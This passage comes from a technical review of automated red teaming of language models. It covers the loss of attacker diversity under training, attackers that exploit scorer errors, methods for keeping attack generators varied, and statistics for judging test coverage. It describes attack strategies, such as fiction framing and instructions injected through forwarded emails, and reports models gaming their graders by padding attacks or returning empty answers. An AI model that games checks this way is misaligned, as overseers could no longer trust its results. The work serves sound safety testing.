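Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce and measure this collapse. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open-weight models. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a classifier judged whether the target had complied, and training updated the attacker. After two updates, Tava trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward depended only on success, and the penalty weight was just 0.005. Tava ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, for 12 rounds each.

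To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests, known as development behaviours, after every update. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. For behaviour b after update u, let d_b(u) be the average distance between all pairs of valid attacks. Attack diversity retention is then

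ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where update 0 is the untrained attacker and both sums run over the behaviours with at least two valid attacks at both points. One behaviour lacked these, which left 25. A value of 1 means that the attacks for a given request are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
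| Retention after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention after round 12, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Each success rate is the share of the 26 behaviours for which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original target, before any of its training. As the attacker improved, it lost nearly two-fifths of its variety in all three runs. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of attack pairs to between 13% and 21%.

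The decline was uneven. Retention rose at first in two runs, reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in run 2. A tester who measured only then would have concluded that training makes an attacker more varied. Later, run 1 recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again, so a single reading is a poor basis for a decision. The formula for the best attacker does not predict these swings, because it describes only where training would end if it ran to completion.

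The mix of attacks changed too. Attacks that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. By the final update they accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, which still used four families of attack regularly. Retention was almost the same in both runs. It measures how similar the attacks on one request are to each other, so it may not show whether an attacker has come to rely on one strategy. Testers therefore need to track the mix of strategies as well as retention.

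Tava lists several reasons for caution. The decision to stop after round 12 was partly due to the budget, but it was made after the results of update 22 had put all three runs below the target of 0.75. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the reported intervals look more certain than they are. The planned tests on held-out requests did not take place. The attacks also grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of variety shrank to about 30%. The intervals for those final estimates stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the evidence for some loss is stronger than the evidence for a loss of more than a quarter.

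The experiment also had no comparison run with a fixed target, so some of the shift towards fiction may have come from the target learning to refuse the other attacks. Some may also have come from bias in the classifier, and no person labelled the strategies. Three similar results from different seeds are still good evidence that this training procedure narrows this attacker, but weak evidence about how far or how quickly another attacker would narrow.

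### When the search exploits the scorer

The search loop raises the share of inputs that the scorer counts as failures, even if the target hasn't failed. Suppose the scorer for the email assistant records a failure whenever the word "payslip" appears beside an outside address. It will then record a failure every time the assistant refuses by replying that it cannot send the payslip to that address. If emails that prompt this refusal start out as common as A and B, 88% of the best attacker's output at β = 0.05 consists of them. The attacker's recorded success rate is then 99%, but its real success rate is 11%.

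*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a similar episode. An automated red-teaming tool reported many successful attacks, but most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The share of reported successes that are real is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ),

where π is the share of attempts that truly succeed, η the chance that the scorer flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless response. *Agentic Security* puts typical pattern-matching scorers at roughly η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3. If 5% of attempts truly succeed, only 14% of the reported successes are real. A search can make matters worse, because it favours the inputs on which the scorer errs and so raises φ as it runs.

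The best evidence of how this develops comes from training models to solve problems graded by a program or another model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews such experiments. In one, training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model found answers that the grader wrongly accepted, and 88% of those answers were empty. In another, where the tests let wrong programs through, the training score rose by 8.37 while performance on held-out problems rose by 0.20. These models were solving tasks rather than attacking a target, but an attacker model has the same incentive to exploit its grader's errors.

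A search can exploit only the loopholes it comes across. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a deliberately faulty grader accepted any mathematical answer that lacked the usual box around the result. A model seeded with such answers began to exploit the flaw after about 300 of them had earned a reward. An unseeded model wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never began exploiting the flaw. A scorer that shows no failures in one search may therefore fail in the next if the new attacker writes differently.

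Bullwinkel and colleagues had to block exploits by both the attacker and the target. The attacker sometimes answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack, so they gave no credit for attacks with formatting that suggested this, such as code blocks and numbered lists. They also gave the target no reward when it answered an English request largely in another alphabet, since this could fool the scorer.

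Scorers can also be biased towards one attack method over another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks with strings of nonsense characters may make the target give rambling replies, which common judge models can misclassify as compliance. A search that chooses between methods would then pick the overrated method more often.

The choice of scorer had a large effect in a 2025 Amazon tournament, where Horal and colleagues' system attacked each of five anonymous coding assistants 200 times. Either human annotators or a static analysis tool, which inspects code for known weaknesses without running it, judged whether an attack had succeeded.

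| Share of 200 attacks | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted by the tool | 30% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 46% | 15.5% |
| Accepted by human annotators | 0% | 10% | 5% | 19.5% | 3% |
| Overall success rate | 30% | 23.5% | 47.5% | 66% | 15.5% |

The tool accepted about 293 of the 1,000 attacks and the annotators accepted 75, though Horal and colleagues elsewhere give the second figure as 85. For four of the five targets, the two rates roughly add up to the overall rate, which suggests that the tool and the annotators mostly credited different attacks. The figures therefore don't show that the annotators rejected most of what the tool accepted. The table does show that the choice of scorer can reverse a comparison, since target 1 looks weaker than target 2 when the tool scores the attacks and stronger when the annotators do.

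The search may also have favoured attacks that met the tool's standards. The judge model that guided it was trained partly on the tool's labels. Against target 1, 180 of the system's 200 attacks came from two families that the tool often accepted, and annotators accepted none of them.

Horal and colleagues chose that judge for its precision. It missed a quarter of the malicious code in their test set, but 88% of what it flagged was malicious. They rejected a judge that caught 99% because only 63% of its flags were correct, and false alarms would have misdirected the planner. Perez and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed failures, which suits a single batch of tests. In a search, however, false alarms are also rewarded, so the next batch will contain more like them.

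### A second scorer and hand checks

A second scorer can catch many of these errors if a failure counts only when both scorers agree. In the earlier example, 14% of reported successes were real. Adding a second scorer that flags 90% of real successes and 10% of harmless responses raises that to 59%, provided the two scorers make mistakes independently. If two judge models have similar training, their mistakes may not be independent, so it is better to pair a judge model with code that checks whether a document left the mailbox than with another judge model.

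*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used this approach in tests where agents were told to cheat on computing tasks. Some agents ignored the instruction and solved the task properly, so passing a task's automatic check did not prove cheating. The researchers therefore counted a pass as successful cheating only if a judge model also labelled it a real exploit. Repairs to the checks had appeared to cut successful cheating by 22.5 percentage points, but under the stricter count the cut was 18.8 points.

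The second scorer should not contribute to the reward, because a search rewarded by both scorers will favor inputs that fool both. A separate scorer can also give early warning of a problem. If the attack success rate rises on the first scorer but stays flat on the second, the attacker has probably found a weakness in the first.

People should also read the highest-scoring cases, since these often include exploits of the scorer. If one in ten of these cases is false in the same way, a tester who reads 50 of them at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. Once the search has narrowed, the top 50 may be near-copies of a single email, so it is better to read a few from each family. These checks are for finding flaws in the scorer and don't replace a random sample from the whole log.

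## Keeping a generator varied

Training an attack generator on success alone makes its attacks less varied, so variety has to come from another part of the design. A tester can vary the generator's inputs, change the reward, change how the program stores successful attacks, or change the target. The simplest of these methods need only different prompts, while the most demanding need many hours of computing and a copy of the target that the tester can retrain.

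### Varying what goes in

The simplest step is to give the generator more varied starting material. For the email assistant, a tester could request messages from a landlord, a recruiter and a school, in English, Hindi and Turkish, and have several attacker models write them.

The seeds, or examples a generator starts from, affect its results even when training follows. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, started with a collection that was mostly hate speech and contained many near-copies. They cut it to 2,500 distinct inputs and added 600 of their own that used different kinds of manipulation. Attackers trained on the new collection did better in both English and Turkish.

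A language model can also write the seeds. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large model list 100 specific examples of each kind of failure and 20 ways to disguise a request, which gives 2,000 combinations per kind. The trained attacker tended to use the example and disguise in its prompt, so its attacks varied with its prompts.

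A generator that writes varied tests in one language may write less varied ones in another. Ozcam and colleagues' Turkish attacks succeeded more often than their English ones but were more alike. When the team switched the target from a 4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter version, the English attacks still had a high success rate, but the Turkish attacks succeeded much less often. The team attributes this drop to the lack of variety, which is plausible, though the larger model may simply handle Turkish better.

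The choice of attacker model can matter even more. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested a single target, Kimi K2.6, using all 49 pairings of seven models as attacker and scorer. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of scorer for 5.6%. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, an average of 58% of tests produced a failure, compared with 13% to 26% for the other six. A tester who had picked one of the weaker attackers would have thought the target much safer. These rates don't show whether a second attacker finds different weaknesses or more examples of the same ones, because they count failures rather than failure classes. To find out, the tester has to compare the failures themselves.

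### Requiring a new combination each round

Varied inputs do little good if the search keeps returning to the same few. Zhang and colleagues address this without any training, by adding a rule to the attacker's instructions. In each round, their program picks one of 12 risk categories and one of 12 strategies, then shows the attacker short descriptions of recent and high-scoring tests. The attacker must then change something, such as the persona, language, format or length of the exchange, and record the change.

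The program usually chooses the category by Thompson sampling. For each category, it draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where n is the number of tests in that category so far and f is the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when n is small, so a category with few tests still gets picked sometimes.

Suppose one category has produced 20 failures in 40 tests and another has produced none in two. If the sampling rule chooses between only these two, it picks the second about 13% of the time. Once the second has had ten tests without a failure, the rule picks it about once in 700 times. But if the target fails one in 20 tests in that category, there is a 60% chance that ten tests will find no failures. On its own, the rule can therefore almost stop testing a category whose failures are merely uncommon.

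One category, malicious tool registration, still dominated both the tests and the failures when Zhang and colleagues tested tool-using agents. The diversity rule could not prevent this because it governs how the attacker writes a test, not which category the test belongs to. A guaranteed minimum number of tests per category would be simple to add. The system found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts, but the two differed in selection, wording and use of memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the diversity rule.

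*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds each instruction for an attacker model from a harmful request and a tactic for disguising it, drawn from public collections of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. A small neural network scores 500 random combinations, the attacker model writes an attack from the highest-scoring one, and the network learns from the result. The program doesn't reuse a combination that has succeeded.

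The researchers ran 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B using random combinations, a cautious setting that favours exploration, and an aggressive setting that favours what has worked.

| | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among the successes | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
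| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The aggressive setting had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one but used fewer different requests, each about four times on average. The blocking rule did not prevent this repetition, because blocking one of the roughly 672 million pairs of request and tactic leaves 13,310 other tactics for the same request. A tester who wants a broad set of failures would do better with the cautious setting, or with a limit on how often each request can succeed.

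Using three tactics per instruction instead of one also increased variety. The aggressive setting's successes against Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725. A run took between 70 and 120 GPU-hours, about the same as a run with random combinations. The main limitation is that the search only recombines requests and tactics that somebody has already documented.

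### Rewarding novelty

A tester who trains the attacker can include variety in its reward. The usual form is

R(x) = s(x) − w · sim(x),

where s(x) is the success score of attack x, sim(x) is its similarity to earlier attacks, and w is the weight of the penalty. Computing the similarity is cheap, since it needs only a small embedding model, but choosing w is hard.

In the previous section, attack family A succeeds 90% of the time and family B succeeds 60% of the time. After many attacks from A, a new one has a similarity of 0.8 to the record, while one from B has a similarity of 0.2. B then has a higher reward than A only if w is above 0.5. If w is 1.2, however, the rewards for both families are below zero once both are familiar. A strange message that works 5% of the time but resembles nothing earlier has a reward of 0.05, so the attacker does best by writing strange messages that rarely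 work.

Curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong et al., 2024) adds several penalties for attacks that resemble those from earlier batches. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) compares it with the paper's own method, which separates what an attack should achieve from how it does so.

In the method's first step, a language model writes thousands of varied goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target did what the goal describes. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at each goal. Its reward for novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt in the series. Averaging over all earlier attempts could hide a copy. If an attack copies one of ten earlier attempts and has a similarity of 0.1 to the other nine, its average similarity is only 0.19, but its highest is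 1.

In the fullest version, novelty depends only on tactic. An attack's embedding reflects both its goal and its tactic, so the researchers identify the directions that correspond to goals and remove them. Two attacks with the same storyline then count as similar even if their goals differ.

They also multiply the parts of the reward instead of subtracting a penalty, so an attack has to be reasonably good on every part to earn much. In the example above, a familiar attack from A would earn 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and one from B would earn 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, both still more than the strange message's 0.05.

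The table gives the results of attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe text, averaged over three training runs. Success is the share of attempts that a moderation classifier flagged, and higher variety scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success | Variety | Variety of style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted with one example, untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
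| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals first, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals first, rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals first, rewarded for differing in tactic | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding differences in tactic produced attacks much more varied in style than the curiosity-driven attacker's, and their average success rate was no lower than that attacker's 69%. However, that 69% is an unreliable benchmark because success varied greatly between the curiosity-driven attacker's three runs.

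Beutel and colleagues also report two ways the attacker earned reward without doing what they wanted. It could make attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text, so they added a penalty for length. It also largely ignored its assigned goals, because half of its success score came from the general moderation classifier, which was easier to satisfy than the question about the specific goal. When the researchers counted only attempts that achieved the assigned goal, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time, and the two versions rewarded for difference succeeded just 3% of the time. The problem did not arise in their prompt-injection tests, where the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. In those tests, the fullest version succeeded in 35% of attempts, with a style variety of 0.62.

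Padmakumar and colleagues tried a simpler novelty term and got mixed results. They collected attacks from the attacker model before training, then rewarded it during training for producing attacks unlike those. In one configuration, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of failure used in training but more often on kinds it had not trained for. Its successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained attacker's. When the researchers added the same term to the configuration that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They weighted success and novelty equally in every run and lacked the computing power to try other weights. Each result comes from a single run, so the gain might not recur. The collapse is still a good reason to test a novelty term on a short run first, since one pass through their training data took about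 15 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

Their term also fails to reward differences among the new attacks. It only rewards distance from a fixed set of old ones, so an attacker could earn the full bonus by switching to one unfamiliar kind of attack and using only that.

### Keeping one attack per cell

A quality-diversity archive keeps attacks varied by storing them in a grid. The tester might use eight kinds of harm as rows and six styles of attack as columns, and each of the 48 cells holds at most one attack. The program picks a stored attack, has a language model rewrite it for another cell, and runs the result on the target. If that cell is empty, the program stores the new attack there. Otherwise, a scorer compares the two attacks, and the program keeps the more effective one.

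One way to keep a generator varied is to sort its attacks into a grid and keep only one per cell, even if the search finds 500 that succeed. The empty cells show where it has found nothing. The attacker needs no training, because prompting a model to rewrite attacks is enough. Designing the grid takes the most effort. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known example for language models. Beutel and colleagues credit it with producing diverse attacks but point out that people have to specify more of the dimensions of variety in advance.

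Rainbow Teaming compares less well with later methods on success rate, the share of behaviours for which an attack worked. Zymet and colleagues report 93.4% for their own method against Llama 3 70B on HarmBench, a public list of harmful behaviours, with up to 150 attempts at each behaviour. They quote 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming, a figure taken from another team's comparison. That figure doesn't measure how varied the attacks were, and variety is the main reason to keep an archive.

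An archive keeps only one attack per cell, so if two attacks in the same cell expose different weaknesses, the program discards one of them. Testers should therefore log every successful attack separately. Scoring mistakes can also persist. If the scorer gives a harmless reply the highest possible score, no real failure can displace it, and the cell appears to contain a successful attack. Such mistakes are easier to catch in an archive of 48 attacks, which a person can check in an afternoon, than in a log of thousands.

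### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. Suppose the reward is the success rate, which is 90% for attacks in family A and 60% for those in family B. If the two families contain equally many possible attacks, A makes up 60% of the output and B 40%, the same ratio as 90 to 60.

Training minimises

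(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²,

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes attack x, R(x) is its reward, and Z is a constant that the training also learns. The expression is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes an attack less often than its reward justifies, training makes that attack more likely, even if another family earns more.

In practice, the split is often less even than 60 to 40. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which gives the same distribution that the previous section derived for the best attacker under a KL penalty. At β = 0.05, A would again be about 403 times as common as B. The advantage of a GFlowNet is then in its training, which can keep reusing stored attacks so that a rare success from early in the run is not lost.

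The number of possible attacks in each family also matters, because a GFlowNet weights individual texts rather than families. If A can be worded in ten times as many ways as B, A will be 15 times as common even when the reward is the raw success rate.

Ozcam and colleagues report that GFlowNet training, followed by further training on the successful attacks, raised the attacker's success rate from 8% to 79%. The attacks did not become less varied, as their average similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.54, though the researchers still consider 0.54 high. They compared the result with the attacker before this training, not with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

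### Retraining the target so that solved attacks stop paying

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNets also settled on the easiest successes, so they changed the target during the search. The attacker trains against the target for a while, and the program collects the attacks that work. It then trains a copy of the target to refuse them, resets the attacker to its starting state, clears its stored attacks and starts again. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. After five rounds, the program trains a final attacker on the successes from every round.

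Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%. Access is the greater obstacle, because testers need a copy of the target they can retrain. A developer has one, but an outside tester working through a public interface usually does not.

The researchers used four small target models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In their examples for the smallest model, ordinary reinforcement learning, a novelty reward and a GFlowNet each produced attacks in only one hazard category. The GFlowNet's examples were all about finding out where someone lives. The researchers' own method reached six of the 11 categories.

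This result is encouraging, but the count depends on the classifier that assigned the categories, which also did the scoring during training. One of the six categories was counted because of an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which few people would consider an attack.

A better test is whether training a target on one method's attacks protects it from the other's. Averaged over the four targets, about 28% of the attacks from Yun and colleagues' method got past targets trained to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks, while only 0.2% of the GFlowNet's attacks got past targets trained to refuse those from Yun and colleagues' method. The paper's headline claim of a more than 400-fold gain comes from dividing 31.28% by 0.07%, the corresponding figures for a single target. That ratio means little because its denominator is so close to zero, but the gap between the averages is still clear.

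The new method's attacks were more varied but somewhat less successful. When rerun on the original targets, 89% of them worked, compared with 97% of the GFlowNet's. Testers should always rerun the collected attacks on the original, because the later rounds find weaknesses in a retrained copy that users will never interact with.

Retraining the target is not enough by itself to keep the attacker varied. Tava's target also learned to refuse attacks that had succeeded, yet the attacker lost nearly two-fifths of its variety. Resetting the attacker between rounds may explain some of the difference, though the two experiments also used different models, training methods and measures of variety.

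### Variety counts only where someone measures it

Suppose again that the email assistant obeys instructions inside forwarded messages. An attacker writes ten emails that exploit this, with subjects such as a dental appointment, a parking fine and a school trip. The wording also differs, so their average similarity is only 0.2. Each email succeeds 90% of the time, and with w = 0.5 each scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The log lists them as ten novel attacks, although they all belong to one failure class.

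Suppose the attacker finds that the assistant also confuses two contacts with the same surname. The email that exposes this works 40% of the time and happens to be about dental appointments, so its similarity to the earlier emails is 0.6. Its reward is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, the lowest of the eleven emails, even though it is the only one that exposes a new weakness.

The same problem affects the other methods. An archive with a row for each subject would store the ten emails in ten different cells. A rule that requires a new persona or topic would accept all ten. A GFlowNet would give each wording its own share of the output.

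Attacks can score high on variety and still be much alike. In an experiment by Beutel and colleagues, curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to human readers, although their variety scores seemed high. Yun and colleagues found that attacks could be far apart in their embeddings while nearly all belonged to one category. They therefore measured how often two attacks fall into different categories, but that measure cannot detect a loss of variety within a category. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks produced with their novelty term, they saw no new features, even though the measured variety had risen.

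Retraining the target partly avoids the problem because the tester doesn't have to define variety in advance. If the target learns to refuse all ten forwarded-message emails after seeing three, the other seven stop earning a reward. But this depends on how far the refusals generalise. If the target learns to refuse only emails about dentists, rewordings will continue to earn a reward. If it starts refusing anything with a forwarded message, the attacker may miss other weaknesses involving such messages. Yun and colleagues checked that the retrained target kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but none of the six tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

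Testers should therefore check variety with a measure that the reward does not use, and have someone read a sample from each supposed family. The table lists common symptoms of narrowing and the remedies most likely to help for each.

| Symptom | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Successful attacks share a phrase or an opening | Remove near-copies from the seeds and penalise similarity to the closest earlier attack |
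| Topics vary but the tactic stays the same | Reward differences in tactic after removing the part of the embedding that reflects the goal |
| Attacks grow longer as their novelty scores rise | Penalise length |
| One category takes most of the tests | Guarantee each category a minimum number of tests, or keep one attack per cell |
| Attacks vary but ignore their assigned goals | Score each attack only on its own goal |
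| The attacker keeps returning to weaknesses it has already found | Retrain a copy of the target to refuse them and reset the attacker |
| Success collapses after the tester adds a novelty term | Lower the term's weight, or multiply success by novelty instead of subtracting a penalty |

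## Measuring what has been covered and deciding when to stop

Even a varied generator eventually stops finding new kinds of failure. Either the target has few left, or the generator has run out of new kinds of test to write, and the test log looks the same in both cases. The tester can use the log to estimate how much more the same generator would find, but needs a different generator or records of real use to learn what it cannot find.

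### Counting failure classes

A generator can keep finding the same kind of failure indefinitely, so counting classes of failure measures progress better than counting individual failures. To sort failures by cause, the tester can remove the suspected trigger from a failed test and run it again. If the email assistant leaked a document after reading an instruction inside a forwarded message, she deletes the instruction and repeats the test several times, since replies vary. Two failures belong to the same class if the same kind of deletion prevents both.

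She then keeps a running total of classes, as in this invented example.

| Tests run | Failures | Failure classes found | Classes seen exactly once | Chance that the next test shows a new class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 31 | 14 | 9 | 3.6% |
| 500 | 64 | 21 | 12 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 128 | 30 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 2,000 | 251 | 40 | 12 | 0.6% |

The failure rate stays steady at about one in every eight tests, while new classes of failure become rarer. A plot of classes found against tests run would rise steeply and then flatten, but it is hard to judge by eye how much further it would rise.

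### The Good–Turing estimate

The last column of the table is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next test shows a new class is about

f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and n is the number of tests, including those that passed. After 2,000 tests, this gives 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

The reason is that any one of the 2,000 tests could have come last. It would then have shown a new class only if no other test showed the same one, which is true of 12 tests. The chance that the last test shows a new class is therefore 12 in 2,000, and the chance for test 2,001 should be about the same.

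The estimate, f₁/n, is slightly too high on average. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ on each test, f₁/n averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, while the true chance of a new class averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Chance variation matters more than this bias when the counts are this small. Another 2,000 tests from the same generator could easily have produced 8 or 16 classes seen exactly once, for an estimate of 0.4% or 0.8%.

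Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives formulas for looking further ahead. If f₂ classes have appeared exactly twice, roughly f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂) classes remain unseen, and this tends to be an underestimate. Running m more tests should then reveal about

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

of them. Suppose six classes in the example have appeared twice. Then about 12 remain, and another 2,000 tests should reveal about eight. By then, the chance of a new class on each test would be about 0.2%. A tester can weigh eight more classes against the cost of doubling the run.

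All these figures depend on the rule for grouping failures. The estimate is 12.6% if the tester treats every wording as its own class, because all 251 failures are then unique, but it is zero if she sorts them into five broad categories with dozens of failures each. She should choose the rule before counting and use the same one for every run she compares.

### How the estimate performed on ordinary software

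*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. Its classes were mostly paths, the routes that inputs take through the program's code. Software can identify paths without human judgement, so they are much easier to count than a language model's failures.

One fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was about eight in ten million. The fuzzer had found no crashes. Since a crash would have counted as a new path, each figure was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

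The time since the last discovery was much less reliable. At 12 hours it was 18 minutes, and at 24 hours it was 31 seconds, even though new paths had become about ten times rarer. A rule such as "stop after an hour without a new failure" therefore depends heavily on luck.

Estimates of the total number of paths were rougher. The 12-hour figures implied about 6,370 paths, but after a week the estimate had fallen to 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392.

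Böhme also ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the fuzzer's built-in stopping rule would have ended the runs after six hours, when they had found 1,041 paths on average. That was only an estimated 86% of the total, and the runs later reached 1,444 paths. But the estimates can mislead. One run on libjpeg-turbo seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after about 65 hours.

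Such jumps happen because the fuzzer builds on inputs that open up new parts of the program, so paths that were almost unreachable become common. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each path stays fixed. An attacker model in training breaks this assumption more severely, because every update changes what it writes. If it starts repeating the same few classes, f₁/n falls even though the target hasn't improved.

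The tester can fix this in two ways. She can freeze the generator at the end of the search, draw a fresh batch of independent tests, and count how many show a class missing from the log. This directly estimates what the frozen generator would still find, though a generator that has narrowed will find little. Or she can treat a whole search as one trial and repeat it from scratch. If seven classes each turn up in only one of ten searches, an eleventh search should find about 0.7 new ones. Running ten searches takes ten times as much testing as running one, but this method also covers classes that a search finds early and then abandons.

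### A generator's figure does not describe the users

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the same fraction, f₁/n, to assess how likely a user is to meet a defect that testing missed. They point out that the answer depends on who or what drew the sample, because a defect is common in a fuzzer's sample if the fuzzer often triggers it, and common in a sample drawn by users if many of them meet it.

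Suppose 5% of the email assistant's real traffic is in languages that the generator never writes. The 0.6% figure does not apply to that traffic. Even if the generator matched the other 95% perfectly, the chance that a real email shows a new class could be anywhere from 0.57%, if no email in those languages shows one, to 5.57%, if every email in them does. More tests from the same generator would barely narrow that range.

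Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug lists, because people usually file a defect only once, however many users it affected. The number of users affected by each defect has to come from something like automatic crash reports. An assistant that quotes the wrong rent doesn't crash, so its developer would need another way to notice the error.

They tested the method only on simulated data. With 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. The estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. It was at least as high as the true figure in 53% of the simulated samples with 25 encounters, and in 89% with 100.

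They also argue that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects, but this holds only until somebody makes a repair. Suppose the assistant crashes on every email with an attachment and the tester has seen this 300 times. The crash then adds nothing to f₁, but once the developers fix it, any mistakes in handling attachments can reach users for the first time. Fresh tests are therefore needed after each repair.

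### What zero failures can show

If the generator finds no failures, no failure class has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Ten clean tests are too few to justify that estimate, so testers use a different calculation. If the target fails with probability p on each test, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean tests the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n (the rule of three).

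For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, that still allows 10,000 failures a day.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from real use and that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer catches only 80%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Lack of independence can raise it more. Suppose the 3,000 tests come from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.34%. An adaptive search departs further from the assumptions because it chooses each test based on earlier results.

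*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, APIsec Research Labs, 2026) uses this arithmetic to work out which safety claims a test set can support. It argues that the value of a safety benchmark depends on how rare the failure is, and rejects the view that such benchmarks are close to worthless. The table applies to independent tests. Its second column uses 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The last column gives the number of clean tests needed to multiply by ten the odds that the model has half the stated failure rate rather than the full rate.

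| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests show no failure | Tests needed to bring that chance below 5% | Clean tests needed for a tenfold shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A few hundred tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But passing 520 tests is almost no evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, because a model with that failure rate would almost always pass them all. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence, which seems right for static tests.

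Kaur also reports that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 tests is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 tests. Seeing only one failure therefore also favours the safer model, though less strongly than seeing none.

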